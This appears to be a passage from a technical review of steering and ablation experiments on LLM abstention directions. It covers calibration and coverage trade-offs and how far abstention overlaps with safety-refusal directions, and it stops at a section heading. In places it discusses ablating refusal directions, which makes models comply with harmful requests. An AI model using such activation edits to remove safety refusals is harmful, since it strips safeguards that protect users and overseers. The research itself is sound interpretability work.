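The table shows results for the linear probe's direction, SAE latent 2191 and the directly optimised direction. The dose is the length of the subtracted vector divided by the activation's average length, about 1,640.

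| Direction subtracted | Abstentions that became wrong, dose 0.3 | Correct answers that survived, dose 0.3 | Abstentions that became wrong, dose 1.2 | Correct answers that survived, dose 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 16 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Latent 2191 | 21 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Optimised | 23 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 27 of 30 |

With the probe direction at the lower dose, 12 of the 30 abstentions remained and 16 became wrong answers, so at most 2 became correct. Even those 2 are doubtful, because Qwen3-1.7B had marked 235 of the original responses correct and the stricter Gemini grader marked 45 of those wrong. With the other two directions, at least 6 abstentions remained, so at most 3 became correct with latent 2191 and at most 1 with the optimised direction.

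One question was about the 2024 Golden Lion, the top prize at the Venice Film Festival. The unmodified model's answer was that there had been no official announcement as of its knowledge cutoff. After the subtraction, its answer gave the festival's dates as 2 to 14 September 2024, but the festival ran from 28 August to 7 September.

#### Controls and large doses

Kazei repeated the procedure with three random directions and with a probe trained on shuffled labels. At a dose of 0.3, these controls left 29 or 30 of the 30 abstentions in place, compared with 6 to 12 for the real directions. The real directions therefore caused the fall in abstention at that dose.

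At 1.2 this is less certain, because one of the random directions turned 16 of the 30 abstentions into wrong answers. Kazei warns that a vector longer than the activation can change the behaviour through its size alone. A result for latent 2191 also suggests this effect. Although adding it should make abstention more likely, a dose of 1.8 turned 23% of the abstentions into wrong answers.

The lower dose is also close to an ablation on these questions, though only at one token and only after the last layer. The activations for abstentions had an average cosine of 0.36 with the probe direction, so their component along it was about 0.36 × 1,640 ≈ 590. The dose of 0.3 subtracts 500, leaving about 90. The dose of 1.2 subtracts 2,000, leaving about −1,410, which is far from anything the model computes when it abstains.

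#### Scoring the lower dose

On the 60 questions that the model had either answered correctly or abstained on, its score was 30, because it had answered 30 correctly and abstentions earn no points. Subtracting the probe direction at a dose of 0.3 leaves at most 32 correct answers, 16 wrong ones and 12 abstentions.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Score before | Highest possible score after | Estimated change over all 784 questions |
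|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 32 | +10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 30 | 16 | −69 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 30 | −16 | −225 |

An evaluation that scores only accuracy would record a small improvement. At most 2 of the 18 released answers were correct, so any penalty above one eighth of a point per wrong answer turns the improvement into a loss. A penalty of one eighth corresponds to t = 1/9, the highest accuracy the released answers could have had.

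The groups are equal in size, so they don't reflect how often each outcome occurs. The last column therefore applies the proportions from the 30 abstentions to all 147 abstentions in Kazei's full set, which gives about 78 new wrong answers and 10 new correct ones. These frequencies are still specific to the benchmark, because Kazei wrote many of its questions to elicit abstentions.

These estimates are rough. All 30 correct answers stayed correct with the probe direction, but with so few questions the true rate of loss could be as high as about 10%. That would be 23 or 24 of the 235 correct answers, more than the 10 gained. At some doses, up to 3 of 30 previously wrong answers became correct. If the same share of all 402 wrong answers became correct at this dose, the gain would cancel the estimated loss at t = 0.5 but not at t = 0.75. The estimates are best read as the loss from the released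 answers alone.

#### Other models

The subtraction worked less well in Gemma 2 2B. Kazei subtracted the model's own probe direction at layer 19, at doses below the activation's length, and 26 to 30 of the 30 abstentions remained. Ferrando and colleagues had greatly reduced abstention in the same model by removing a different direction from all the weights, so Kazei's weaker result is probably due to the direction or the place of the edit, rather than to abstention being hard to remove in Gemma.

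In Llama 3.2 3B, 3 of 15 abstentions became confabulations, including the answer *X-Men '97* to a question about *Deadpool & Wolverine*. The vector was about eight times as long as the activation, so by Kazei's own standard this result is weak evidence about the direction.

### Whether abstention hides knowledge

The case for removing abstention rests on the idea that models abstain on questions they could have answered. Written out, the argument has four premises:

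1. On some of the questions where a model abstains, it has the correct answer stored.
2. The abstention direction is what keeps this answer out of the response.
3. Without the direction, the model outputs the stored answer and not a false one.
4. The correct answers gained are worth more than the wrong answers released with them.

#### Is the answer there?

Models sometimes abstain on questions they can answer. The clearest evidence comes from the true-or-false questions in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*. Without the "Unknown" option, the models correctly answered on average about 66% of the questions they had abstained on, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When asked why they had abstained, the models said the question was unanswerable in 94.6% to 100% of cases, so asking a model why it abstained is a poor way to find the questions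 it could have answered.

The figure of 66% overstates what the models knew, because half of all guesses on a true-or-false question are right. If the models knew a share k of the answers and guessed the rest, then

k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.66

which gives k = 0.32. About a third of these abstentions hid an answer. The remaining two thirds were on questions where, on this simple model, the best available response was a coin flip.

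Kazei's abstentions are a much harder test of the premise because they were all on questions about events after the training cutoff. Qwen3-1.7B had picked up some of these facts anyway and got 28% right (95 of 341) when it didn't abstain. The 18 released answers were right at most 11% of the time, as we would expect if the model abstained where it had less information, but the sample is too small to rule out a true accuracy of 28%.

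#### Does the direction hold the answer back?

In Gemma 2 2B, removing the unknown-entity latent's direction might restore fact retrieval as well as stop the abstention, because steering with that latent also lowers the attention of the heads that retrieve facts. Che and Li's experiment with common and rare names is evidence against a large effect, because copying the known-entity latent's value from the common name recovered none of the lost accuracy.

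Kazei's edit can't test this mechanism because it changes only the first word of the response. It can let the model give an answer that it would retrieve anyway once it began to answer, but it can't fix a retrieval that failed because an earlier layer had marked the name as unfamiliar. Removing the direction from all the weights could do both, which is one reason the missing count of correct answers in Ferrando and colleagues' experiment matters.

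#### Does the correct answer come out?

A model can store a fact and still produce something else. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how often chat models could reach a correct answer on 4,000 PopQA questions. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B, and allowed them to answer "I don't know". They counted a correct answer as reachable if the model's most probable response or any of five random samples was right.

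The models abstained on 57% to 78% of the questions and got 11% to 21% right. Few of the wrong answers were to questions that the model got right in at least one of five samples. There were 71 in Llama, 33 in Qwen and 35 in Gemma, at most 14%, 14% and 4% of each model's wrong answers. These counts are too low because five samples can all miss an answer that the model sometimes gives. If it gives the correct answer with probability p each time, all five miss it with probability (1 − p)⁵, which is 77% for p = 0.05 and 44% for p = 0.15. But an answer that the model gives one time in twenty is also unlikely to appear when abstention is blocked.

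Sadeghi and Becker then steered the models towards abstention, along the difference in means between questions without a reachable answer and questions with one. Where a correct answer was reachable, this corrected 11% of wrong answers in Llama and 3% in each of the other two models. Steering along a random direction with the same side effect on unrelated text corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. They conclude that steering changed which of the nearly tied answers the model gave and did not retrieve the fact.

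Kazei's attempt to steer Qwen3-1.7B along a direction that separates correct from wrong answers fits this reading. At the largest dose, 17% of the wrong answers became correct, whether Kazei added the direction or subtracted it. Across all doses, the corrections came from only 10 of the 30 questions, and most came from 5 of those. On some of these questions the model had narrowly missed a famous fact, so almost any disturbance could bring out the right answer.

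Neither experiment removes abstention from questions with a reachable answer. Sadeghi and Becker labelled such questions but steered only towards "unknown". Their results still show that a direction can control whether a model answers without improving its answers.

#### Is the exchange worth it?

The true-or-false results are the most favourable evidence for removal, but even there the net effect depends on the penalty for wrong answers. For every 100 abstentions that the experimenters blocked, the models gave about 66 correct and 34 wrong answers. Blocking them therefore gained 32 points at t = 0.5 but lost 36 at t = 0.75.

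Guessing loses more points on open questions, where a guess is almost never right. If the models knew the answers to 32 of 100 open questions and had to guess the other 68, they would lose 36 points overall at t = 0.5. Kazei's released answers did even worse. The gains therefore outweigh the losses only where wrong answers carry a small penalty or where most of the abstentions were mistaken.

Removing abstention only from questions with a reachable answer would be a better trade-off. This may be feasible, because Sadeghi and Becker found that in all three models, a probe on the activations separates questions with and without a reachable answer, abstentions included, better than the uncertainty of the model's first token does. Their steering experiments don't address whether the probe is accurate enough to keep W small.

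### The shortage of ablation results

Subtracting a direction at one place in a model is a poor guide to the effect of removing it from the whole model. Che and Li compared the two on 100 prompts, using a direction for refusing instructions that they found with Arditi and colleagues' method. Zeroing the activation's component along the direction at one layer and one token lowered refusal by 5 percentage points, while ablating the direction at every layer and token lowered refusal by 45. If abstention directions behave similarly, a single subtraction could miss most of the additional answers, both wrong and correct, that full ablation would produce.

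Few experiments both ablate an abstention direction and grade the answers. Ferrando and colleagues removed a direction from the weights but counted only abstentions. Kazei graded the answers but subtracted directions at a single token. Che and Li replaced the direction's value on questions about unknown entities with its value on questions about known ones, but measured abstention, not accuracy. In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025) extracted directions associated with confabulation about unknown entities and changed the models' behaviour by adding those directions, not removing them. Arditi and colleagues found that truthfulness dropped after an ablation, but they removed the direction for safety refusal, not abstention.

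The closest work to the missing experiment used a larger model. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino (2026) looked for Ferrando and colleagues' entity latents in Qwen3.6-27B, a reasoning model. The best single latent, at layer 31, separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814. A linear probe reached 0.887, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. According to Che and Li's summary, ablating several of the features together increased hallucination. Kazei found an effect in the same direction in a model about one sixteenth the size. A full measure of the harm from hallucination would also count the correct answers gained and lost in the same ablation.

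## Strengthening abstention and the effect on calibration

Subtracting an abstention direction from Qwen3-1.7B mostly turned abstentions into wrong answers. Adding such a direction should prevent some wrong answers, but it can also make the model abstain on questions it could answer, so the abstention rate alone isn't enough to judge the result.

### Coverage, selective accuracy and calibration error

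Coverage is the share of questions a model answers, and selective accuracy is its accuracy on those questions:

coverage = (questions answered) / (all questions)

selective accuracy = (questions answered correctly) / (questions answered)

For calibration error, a model's confidence can be the probability it gives its answer, a percentage it states, or how sure its wording sounds. The researcher sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps:

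calibration error = sum over groups of (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 70% of them right, and 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 55% of them right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 5 = 14 percentage points.

### Moving the threshold or improving the ranking

Suppose a model faces ten questions and, if it had to answer them all, would get five right and five wrong. It gives each question an internal score for how likely it is to be right, and it answers only if the score is above a threshold. From the highest score to the lowest, its answers would be:

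right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, wrong, right, wrong, wrong

Raising the threshold makes the model answer fewer questions from the top of this list. A better ranking reorders the list, for example by moving the wrong answer from third place to fifth.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Over-abstentions | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold (top 8) | 5 | 3 | 0 | 80% | 62.5% |
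| Medium threshold (top 5) | 4 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| High threshold (top 2) | 2 | 0 | 3 | 20% | 100% |
| Better ranking (top 4) | 4 | 0 | 1 | 40% | 100% |

A higher threshold removes wrong answers but also right ones. No threshold on the original list gives four right answers and no wrong ones, so that result requires a score that better separates what the model knows from what it doesn't. The score's AUROC is 0.80 in the first three rows and 0.88 in the last.

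Calibration error doesn't distinguish the two changes. If the model states 90% confidence whenever it answers, its calibration error falls from 27.5 points at the low threshold to 10 at the medium one, although the ranking hasn't changed. If it stated 62.5% on all eight answers at the low threshold, its calibration error would be zero, but its confidence wouldn't show which three were wrong. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports AUROC alongside calibration error for this reason.

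In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the models' stated confidence had a calibration error of 16 to 27 points. Remapping the stated values with a function that never reverses the order of two answers cut the error to between 0.5 and 3.2 points, without making the models any better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

Calibration still matters for abstention. If a user wants answers only above 75% confidence, a model with inflated confidence will answer questions that it has a much lower chance of getting right. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that such a model isn't really abstaining below the threshold, whatever its abstention rate, and that evaluations should report calibration and abstention rates together.

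### What a fixed push does

Steering adds the same vector m r to the activation on every question. If the model's decision to abstain depended on a linear score w·x, steering would change that score to

w·(x + m r) = w·x + m (w·r)

The added term is the same for every question, so in a linear model it moves the threshold without changing the ranking. Real models aren't linear, and later layers may respond to steering more strongly on some questions than on others, so whether steering improves the ranking needs to be tested.

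Many steering experiments can't show whether strengthening abstention improves calibration, because they report abstention only on questions where the model should abstain. Ferrando and colleagues, for example, produced near-total abstention in Gemma 2 2B on unknown entities. Part of that result also came from counting stock phrases as abstentions. When Che and Li repeated the steering, they found abstentions in 92.3% of responses using that rule and 79.0% using their own labels. Itai and colleagues measured both kinds of question in Qwen3-4B, and at some layers their direction raised over-abstention on real entities as well as abstention on fictional ones.

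#### Pushing correct answers in Qwen3-1.7B

Kazei measured the cost in correct answers directly, by adding the linear probe's direction on 30 questions that Qwen3-1.7B had answered correctly and 30 that it had answered wrongly. The dose is again relative to the activation's average length. The counts follow from the published percentages:

| Dose | Wrong answers that became abstentions | Correct answers that stayed correct | Correct answers that became wrong | Correct answers that became abstentions |
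|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 of 30 | 26 of 30 (87%) | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 9 of 30 | 17 of 30 (57%) | 9 | 4 |
| 1.8 | 9 of 30 | 16 of 30 (53%) | 10 | 4 |

At a dose of 0.9, the push turned more correct answers into wrong answers than into abstentions. Before the push, the model answered all 60 questions and got half of them right. Afterwards it answered 47 and got at most 20 right, counting any wrong answers that the push corrected, so its selective accuracy fell from 50% to 43% or less. Abstaining on 13 questions chosen at random would have kept selective accuracy at about 50%, so this push did worse than moving a threshold.

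This is probably because Kazei changed only the choice of the first word, so the model often opened with "As of" and then answered. After the forced opening, it still gave the right fact about half the time and a wrong one a third of the time. An edit of the same size (0.3) away from abstention had left all 30 correct answers correct.

#### Uncertain and confident errors

Sadeghi and Becker pushed at a middle layer and at every token from the end of the prompt onwards, which lets the rest of the model respond. They split wrong answers on PopQA by how often the model repeated them. An error was uncertain if the same wrong answer came up in at most two of five random samples, and confident if it came up in at least four. The table shows how much abstention rose, in percentage points:

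| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors | +44 | +30 | +18 |
| Confident errors | +5 | +4 | +2 |
| Correct answers | +7 | +3 | +1 |

The push is worthwhile in Gemma. Judging by the rates, it turned about 70 wrong answers into abstentions and lost only 5 of the 644 correct ones. But about 560 of Gemma's 576 confident errors remained. In Llama, the push removed correct answers at a slightly higher rate than confident errors.

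A higher threshold would produce this pattern. The model already ranks uncertain answers near the threshold, so they flip first. A random direction with the same side effect on unrelated text also moved uncertain errors more than confident ones, though its overall effect was much smaller. Steering towards "unknown" therefore reduces the confabulations a model was already unsure of, but does little about confident ones, which are more likely to mislead a user.

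#### Amplifying the Commit-Abstain Circuit

Nguyen and colleagues strengthened parts of the model instead of adding a direction. In all ten models, they multiplied the outputs of the components they had labelled commitment-promoting or abstention-promoting, and counted both kinds of error on held-out questions. The last row is for a classifier they trained on the circuit's activations.

| | Answered although unanswerable | Abstained although answerable | Sum |
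|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified models | 29.6% | 32.0% | 61.6% |
| Commitment-promoting components, factors up to 3 | 41.8% | 21.0% | 62.8% |
| Abstention-promoting components, factors up to 3 | 19.7% | 41.5% | 61.2% |
| Classifier | about 25% | 12.7% | about 37% |

Moderate amplification lowered one error rate by almost exactly as much as it raised the other, which is strong evidence that it shifts the threshold without changing the separation.

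Larger factors affected false abstentions much more than false answers. Multiplying the commitment-promoting components by 10 nearly eliminated false abstentions, but false answers levelled off well above zero even when the abstention-promoting components were multiplied by as much as 1,000. Nguyen and colleagues describe the rate of false answers as largely unchanged.

The effect levels off because of RMSNorm, which divides the residual stream vector by its root mean square before a layer reads it, keeping its size roughly constant. Suppose the stream holds R = (2, 0) and a component writes h = (0, 1). Multiplying h by 1, 10 and 100 and adding it to R gives (2, 1), (2, 10) and (2, 100), which become about (1.26, 0.63), (0.28, 1.39) and (0.03, 1.41) after normalisation. At a factor of 100, the normalised vector already points almost entirely along h, so a factor of 1,000 has nearly the same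 effect.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the commitment-promoting components can cause the model to answer on their own, while the abstention-promoting ones can only correct a decision largely made by other components. The labels also allow another explanation, that some components labelled abstention-promoting may push towards answering on every question, so amplifying them can't guarantee abstention. The extreme scaling factors are also far outside the range of the models' normal computation.

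### A classifier on the circuit's activations

The classifier in the table's last row uses the same components without changing them. For each question, it takes every circuit component's contribution to the margin at the last token of the prompt, usually a few dozen numbers, along with summary statistics such as their mean and maximum. A small neural network turns these into a probability that the question is answerable, and the system abstains if that probability falls below a threshold. Nguyen and colleagues trained the classifier on half of the questions and tested it on the other half.

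Averaged over ten models and three benchmarks, the classifier made the right decision on 81.4% of questions, 12.2 percentage points more than using the sign of the margin. False abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. If the answerable and unanswerable groups were equal in size, as the baseline figures imply, false answers fell only from about 30% to about 25%. Most of the improvement therefore came from fewer unnecessary abstentions.

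A fixed push couldn't achieve this because the margin sums the contributions and loses their individual values. Suppose two components contribute 4 and −3 on an answerable question and 1 and 0 on an unanswerable one. Both margins are 1, and a push changes both by the same amount. A classifier that gives the second component half the weight scores the answerable question 2.5 and the unanswerable one 1, so a threshold of 2 separates them.

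The evidence supports this explanation. A logistic regression, which can only reweight the contributions, achieved 10.6 points of the 12.2-point gain. The same network trained on an equal number of components from outside the circuit was about as accurate as the sign of the margin (69%), so training alone doesn't explain the gain. But HaMI, an existing detector that reads full activations, reached 79%, so the information isn't found only in the circuit. The classifier's gain over the margin shrank to 6.9 points on two benchmarks it hadn't trained on.

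The classifier sorts questions by whether they have an answer, not by whether the model can answer them correctly, so a made-up birthplace for an obscure but real botanist would count as a correct decision to answer.

### Two signals and two thresholds

As *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* found, spotting unanswerable questions takes a different signal from judging an answer. The study compared the model's confidence in its answer with linear probes on its activations at the end of the prompt. The questions came from SelfAware, a benchmark that mixes ordinary questions with ones that have no determinate answer. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the five models:

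| | Separating right from wrong answers | Separating answerable from unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer | 0.64 to 0.84 | 0.54 to 0.67 |
| Probe on activations | 0.59 to 0.88 | 0.97 to 0.99 |

The probe's near-perfect scores for answerability overstate the signal in the activations, because a classifier given only the words of the question reached 0.87. The paper therefore repeated the test on CREPE, a set of real questions from a Reddit forum, some of which rest on a false premise. There, the wording alone scored 0.59, the trained probes 0.69 to 0.73 and confidence 0.50 to 0.58, so the signal in the activations is real but moderate.

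A system can use both signals by answering only if each is above its own threshold. The study let the system answer at most 15% of unanswerable questions and at most 50% of the questions the model would get wrong. Llama 3.1 8B answered only 16 test questions correctly. Within those limits, it kept 12 of these answers (75%) with two thresholds and 5 (31%) with a threshold on confidence alone. A fitted combination of the two signals kept 13, but separate thresholds let a user set a limit on each kind of mistake.

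A prompt can also push a model the same way on every question. The study tested Llama 3.1 8B on 120 CREPE questions with false premises and 120 with sound ones. Without instructions, the model never challenged a premise. When told to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of the false premises and 57% of the sound ones, and in one case it denied that Neosporin is an antibiotic. When the study used the probe to choose which 35% of questions got the instruction, the model challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound ones. The paper describes this as roughly tripling the precision of the challenges. With equal numbers of false and sound premises, the share of challenges that were justified rose from 56% to 75%, a smaller but still clear gain. Choosing 35% of the questions at random gave 26% and 20%, so the improvement came from the probe.

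### Conditional steering

Conditional steering applies the same idea to activations. A gate g(x), usually a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the push each question receives:

x' = x + g(x) m r

A gated push can improve the ranking if the gate carries information that the model's decision doesn't already use. The fair comparison is with an ungated push that loses the same number of correct answers.

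Sadeghi and Becker made that comparison, using a gate that applied the push only if a probe rated the question as unlikely to have a reachable correct answer. With the same loss of correct answers, abstention on uncertain errors rose by 29 points with the gate and 25 without it in Llama, 25 and 12 in Qwen, and 17 and 15 in Gemma. The gate improved the separation in all three models, but by a useful amount only in Qwen. Qwen was also the only model in which the gate met their preset criterion of keeping at least 80% of the gain with at most half of the over-abstention. A gate that used the uncertainty of the first answer token instead of the probe met the criterion only in Llama.

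A gate can have a much larger effect on mathematics problems. Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, used solvable problems and variants made unsolvable by a missing fact or a contradiction. They trained one probe to predict whether a problem was solvable and another to predict whether the model's response would treat it as solvable. Qwen3-4B abstained on 1% of the solvable problems. Strong steering along the second probe's direction, or along the two combined, raised this to 60–80%.

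They then gated the steering, applying it only at tokens where the first probe rated the problem as more likely unsolvable than not. Abstention on solvable problems stayed low, and the model still abstained more often on unsolvable ones. The method also worked in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B, steering changed the internal representations as intended but had no effect on abstention at any strength, with or without the gate.

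*Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli et al., 2026) compared gated steering with changing the threshold alone in LLaVA 1.6 Mistral 7B, which takes images and text, on multiple-choice questions with an "Unanswerable" option. The steering method adds the directions of three SAE latents that are active when the model abstains correctly and subtracts those of three that are active when it answers correctly. The gate makes the steering stronger when the abstention latents are already more active.

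| | Correct on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 37.5% | 33.2% |
| Prompt that encourages abstention | 6.1% | 93.8% |
| Constant added to the logit of "Unanswerable" | 31.2% | 43.3% |
| Steering with directions from raw activations | 33.1% | 45.2% |
| Gated steering with SAE latents | 31.5% | 50.3% |

Adding a constant to one logit can only move the abstention threshold. Gated steering lost about as many correct answers but produced 7 points more abstention, so it improved the separation. The improvement is modest, and steering without SAE latents came close to gated steering on the overall trade-off.

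The gain also depended on why a question had no answer. In a text-only test with Qwen3.5-2B, abstention on flawed mathematics problems rose from 71.0% to 88.2%, while accuracy on sound ones fell from 71.3% to 69.2%. On MuSiQue, where a supporting document is missing, the method gave a worse trade-off than leaving the model unchanged. Hasanov and colleagues conclude that different sources of unanswerability need different signals. Their unanswerable questions had no answer in the image or text provided, so the results don't show how well the method handles facts missing from a model's memory.

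### Matching the wording to the uncertainty

Besides answering confidently or saying "I don't know", a model can hedge, and a direction controls that too. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two quantities. Verbal uncertainty is how much doubt the wording conveys, as scored by a second language model. Semantic uncertainty is how much the meaning of the answer varies when the model answers the same question several times. The study groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups, so five different birthplaces give a high value and five wordings of "Leiden" give a low one.

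Ji and colleagues found the verbal-uncertainty direction by taking the difference between a model's mean activations on questions it answered with much doubt and on questions it answered with little. In Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, adding the direction made the wording of answers more doubtful, and subtracting it made the wording more confident. The direction from one set of trivia questions also worked on two others.

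The problem they wanted to fix was a confident wrong answer on a question where the model's samples disagreed. Their method adds the direction r at a strength that depends on the question x:

x-dependent strength = semantic uncertainty − verbal uncertainty, limited to between 0 and a maximum

The model is therefore not steered if its wording already expresses enough doubt. The table shows averages over the three question sets. Coverage and selective accuracy are calculated from the published rates, with hedged answers counted as answers.

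| | Coverage before → after | Selective accuracy before → after | Confident wrong answers before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% → 72% | 60% → 64% | 32.4% → 22.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 92% → 79% | 49% → 55% | 46.9% → 29.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% → 78% | 43% → 45% | 48.1% → 34.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% → 90% | 68% → 70% | 29.7% → 23.5% |

In Llama 3.1 8B, abstentions rose by 8.8 per 100 questions, while correct answers fell by only 2.1. If the new abstentions had replaced answers at random, about 5 correct answers would have been lost. The method did better than chance because it used information from repeated sampling that was missing from the model's first response. Some of the drop in wrong answers came from steering the model on uncertain questions, whatever the direction. On one question set, random vectors reduced confident wrong answers from 40.2% to 35.2%, and the abstention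 direction reduced them to 26.2%.

Ji and colleagues describe the result as better calibration, because the correlation between verbal and semantic uncertainty rose from 0.34 to 0.55 in Llama 3.1 8B. But the method adds verbal uncertainty exactly where it is lower than semantic uncertainty, so a higher correlation is almost guaranteed if the steering works at all. A higher correlation also doesn't mean that confidence matches accuracy. A model that gives the same false birthplace every time has low semantic uncertainty, and this method would leave its confident wording unchanged. The gap in verbal uncertainty between wrong and correct answers is more informative, and it widened from 0.32 to 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1.

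### Calibration error before and after ablation

Nobody appears to have published a model's calibration error before and after ablating an abstention direction. Ji and colleagues come closest, but they add a direction instead of removing one, and they report the correlation and disagreement between two kinds of uncertainty rather than calibration error. Kazei reports counts of right and wrong answers, but calculating calibration error also requires the model's confidence in each answer.

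An ablation that makes a model answer more questions could raise or lower its calibration error. In the ten-question example, the model at the low threshold abstained on the last two questions, both of which it would have got wrong. If an ablation makes it answer them with the same 90% confidence as the others, its accuracy is 50% and its calibration error rises from 27.5 points to 40. If it answers them with 10% confidence, the error falls to 0.8 × 27.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 24 points, even though the model now gives two more wrong answers.

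## How far abstention and safety refusal share a direction

If abstention and safety refusal depend on the same direction, removing it to make a model comply with harmful requests will also make the model confabulate more. Studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about how much the two behaviours have in common, partly because "the same direction" can mean several things.

Sharing a direction can mean that the directions for abstention and safety refusal point nearly the same way. This is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. For unit vectors, the cosine is the dot product. Sharing a direction can also mean that a probe trained to detect one behaviour detects the other, or that changing the activations along one direction changes the other behaviour.

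These tests can give conflicting results. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two perpendicular refusal directions in one model, where ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. A low cosine similarity therefore doesn't show that two behaviours are independent. A high one can also mislead, because the two directions may share a component unrelated to refusing.

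### Four prompts on one subject

The best evidence for a shared direction comes from Son, Kim and colleagues, in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. Earlier work had taken abstention prompts and harmful prompts from unrelated datasets, so any difference between them could come from topic or style. Son and colleagues instead built sets of four prompts that share a subject and a sentence pattern. One of their worked examples asks how to find somebody's phone number:

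| Prompt | Whose phone number? | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention prompt | Zane Carter, a character in a novel | "I don't know" |
| Safety prompt | Sarah Johnson, who lives in the user's building | Safety refusal |
| Abstention control | The Library of Congress | An answer |
| Safety control | The building's management office | An answer |

A language model wrote 600 pairs of abstention and safety prompts across 20 subjects. Automatic rules and a second model cut these to 384. The researchers then had a model write the controls, and further checks left 269 complete sets. They kept the 213 sets for which all six models under study refused both the abstention and safety prompts and answered both controls. A manual review of 75 sets agreed well with the automatic checks.

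The six models are the chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, plus a copy of each that Son and colleagues trained further, first on abstention and then on safety refusal. Because each copy starts from its original's weights, the six models amount to roughly three independent tests.

### The cosine between the two directions

For each model and layer, Son and colleagues took the activations at the last token of the prompt. They computed an abstention direction (the mean for abstention prompts minus the mean for their controls) and a safety direction in the same way. The cosine between the two rose through the early layers, peaked between a quarter and half of the way through the network, and stayed fairly high after that. These are the peak values:

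| | Original model | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.794 | 0.745 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.789 | 0.750 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.711 | 0.699 |

Random directions would be almost perpendicular, so chance doesn't explain the overlap. Training the models on both behaviours didn't create it either, since that training lowered the cosine slightly in every family. The cosine was 0.781 in Qwen3.5-9B and 0.721 in Gemma 3 12B, both newer models. On a second collection of 125 sets, derived from the safety benchmark XSTest, it was 0.756 in Qwen3.5-9B.

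Son and colleagues conclude that the shared sentence pattern doesn't explain the overlap, because the activations for the two refused prompts were less similar to each other than those for the two controls at every layer of every model. In Llama 3 8B, for example, the cosine was 0.898 for the refused prompts and 0.938 for the controls.

This check leaves another explanation open, which concerns the controls. The instructions for writing them suggested public institutions for both kinds of control, and in the phone number example both controls ask for the number of an organisation or office. If the two controls resemble each other, the two directions share a component simply because each subtracts nearly the same thing. Suppose a, b and c are perpendicular unit vectors that stand for the abstention prompts, the safety prompts and a common set of controls. The two directions are then a − c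 and b − c. Their dot product is 1 and each has length √2, so their cosine is

1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.5

even though a and b have nothing in common. The real controls aren't identical, so the effect is probably smaller than this. But similar controls would also produce the pattern that Son and colleagues observed, with the controls closer to each other than the refused prompts are.

### Why the "common component" looks larger than it is

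Son and colleagues also split each direction into a common part and a part specific to one kind of refusal. They defined the common direction as the unit vector halfway between the two. At the peak layer, each direction's projection onto the common direction was 0.92 to 0.95, and the remainder had a length of 0.32 to 0.39. They took this to mean that the larger part of each direction is shared.

These figures restate the cosine on a scale that makes it look bigger. Let a and b be unit vectors with cosine c. The bisector is (a + b) divided by its length, and

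|a + b|² = a·a + 2a·b + b·b = 2 + 2c

a·(a + b) = 1 + c

so the projection of a onto the bisector is

(1 + c) / √(2 + 2c) = √((1 + c) / 2)

The length of the remainder is √((1 − c) / 2). Neither number contains any information beyond c itself:

| Cosine | Projection onto the bisector | Length of the remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.794 (highest in the six models) | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 0.745 | 0.93 | 0.36 |
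| 0.699 (lowest in the six models) | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| 0 (perpendicular) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| −0.5 (120° apart) | 0.50 | 0.87 |

Two unrelated directions would score 0.71, and two that partly oppose each other could still score 0.5. A projection of 0.93 is high only relative to the 0.71 expected from unrelated directions.

The cosine is easier to interpret. At the peak layers, the abstention and safety directions are 37° to 46° apart, so the component of either one along the other accounts for 49% to 63% of its squared length. By this measure, about half of each direction is shared, which is a lot, but much less than "0.92 to 0.95" suggests.

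A separate test doesn't have this problem. The researchers trained one probe to separate all refused prompts from all controls, and another to separate abstention prompts from safety prompts. Compared with probes trained on shuffled labels, the first gained about 0.45 in AUROC, close to the maximum gain of 0.5, and the second gained about 0.11. The models' activations at the last token of the prompt therefore distinguish refused prompts from answered ones much more strongly than they distinguish the two kinds of refusal. Similar controls could also contribute to this result.

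### Probes that transfer one way

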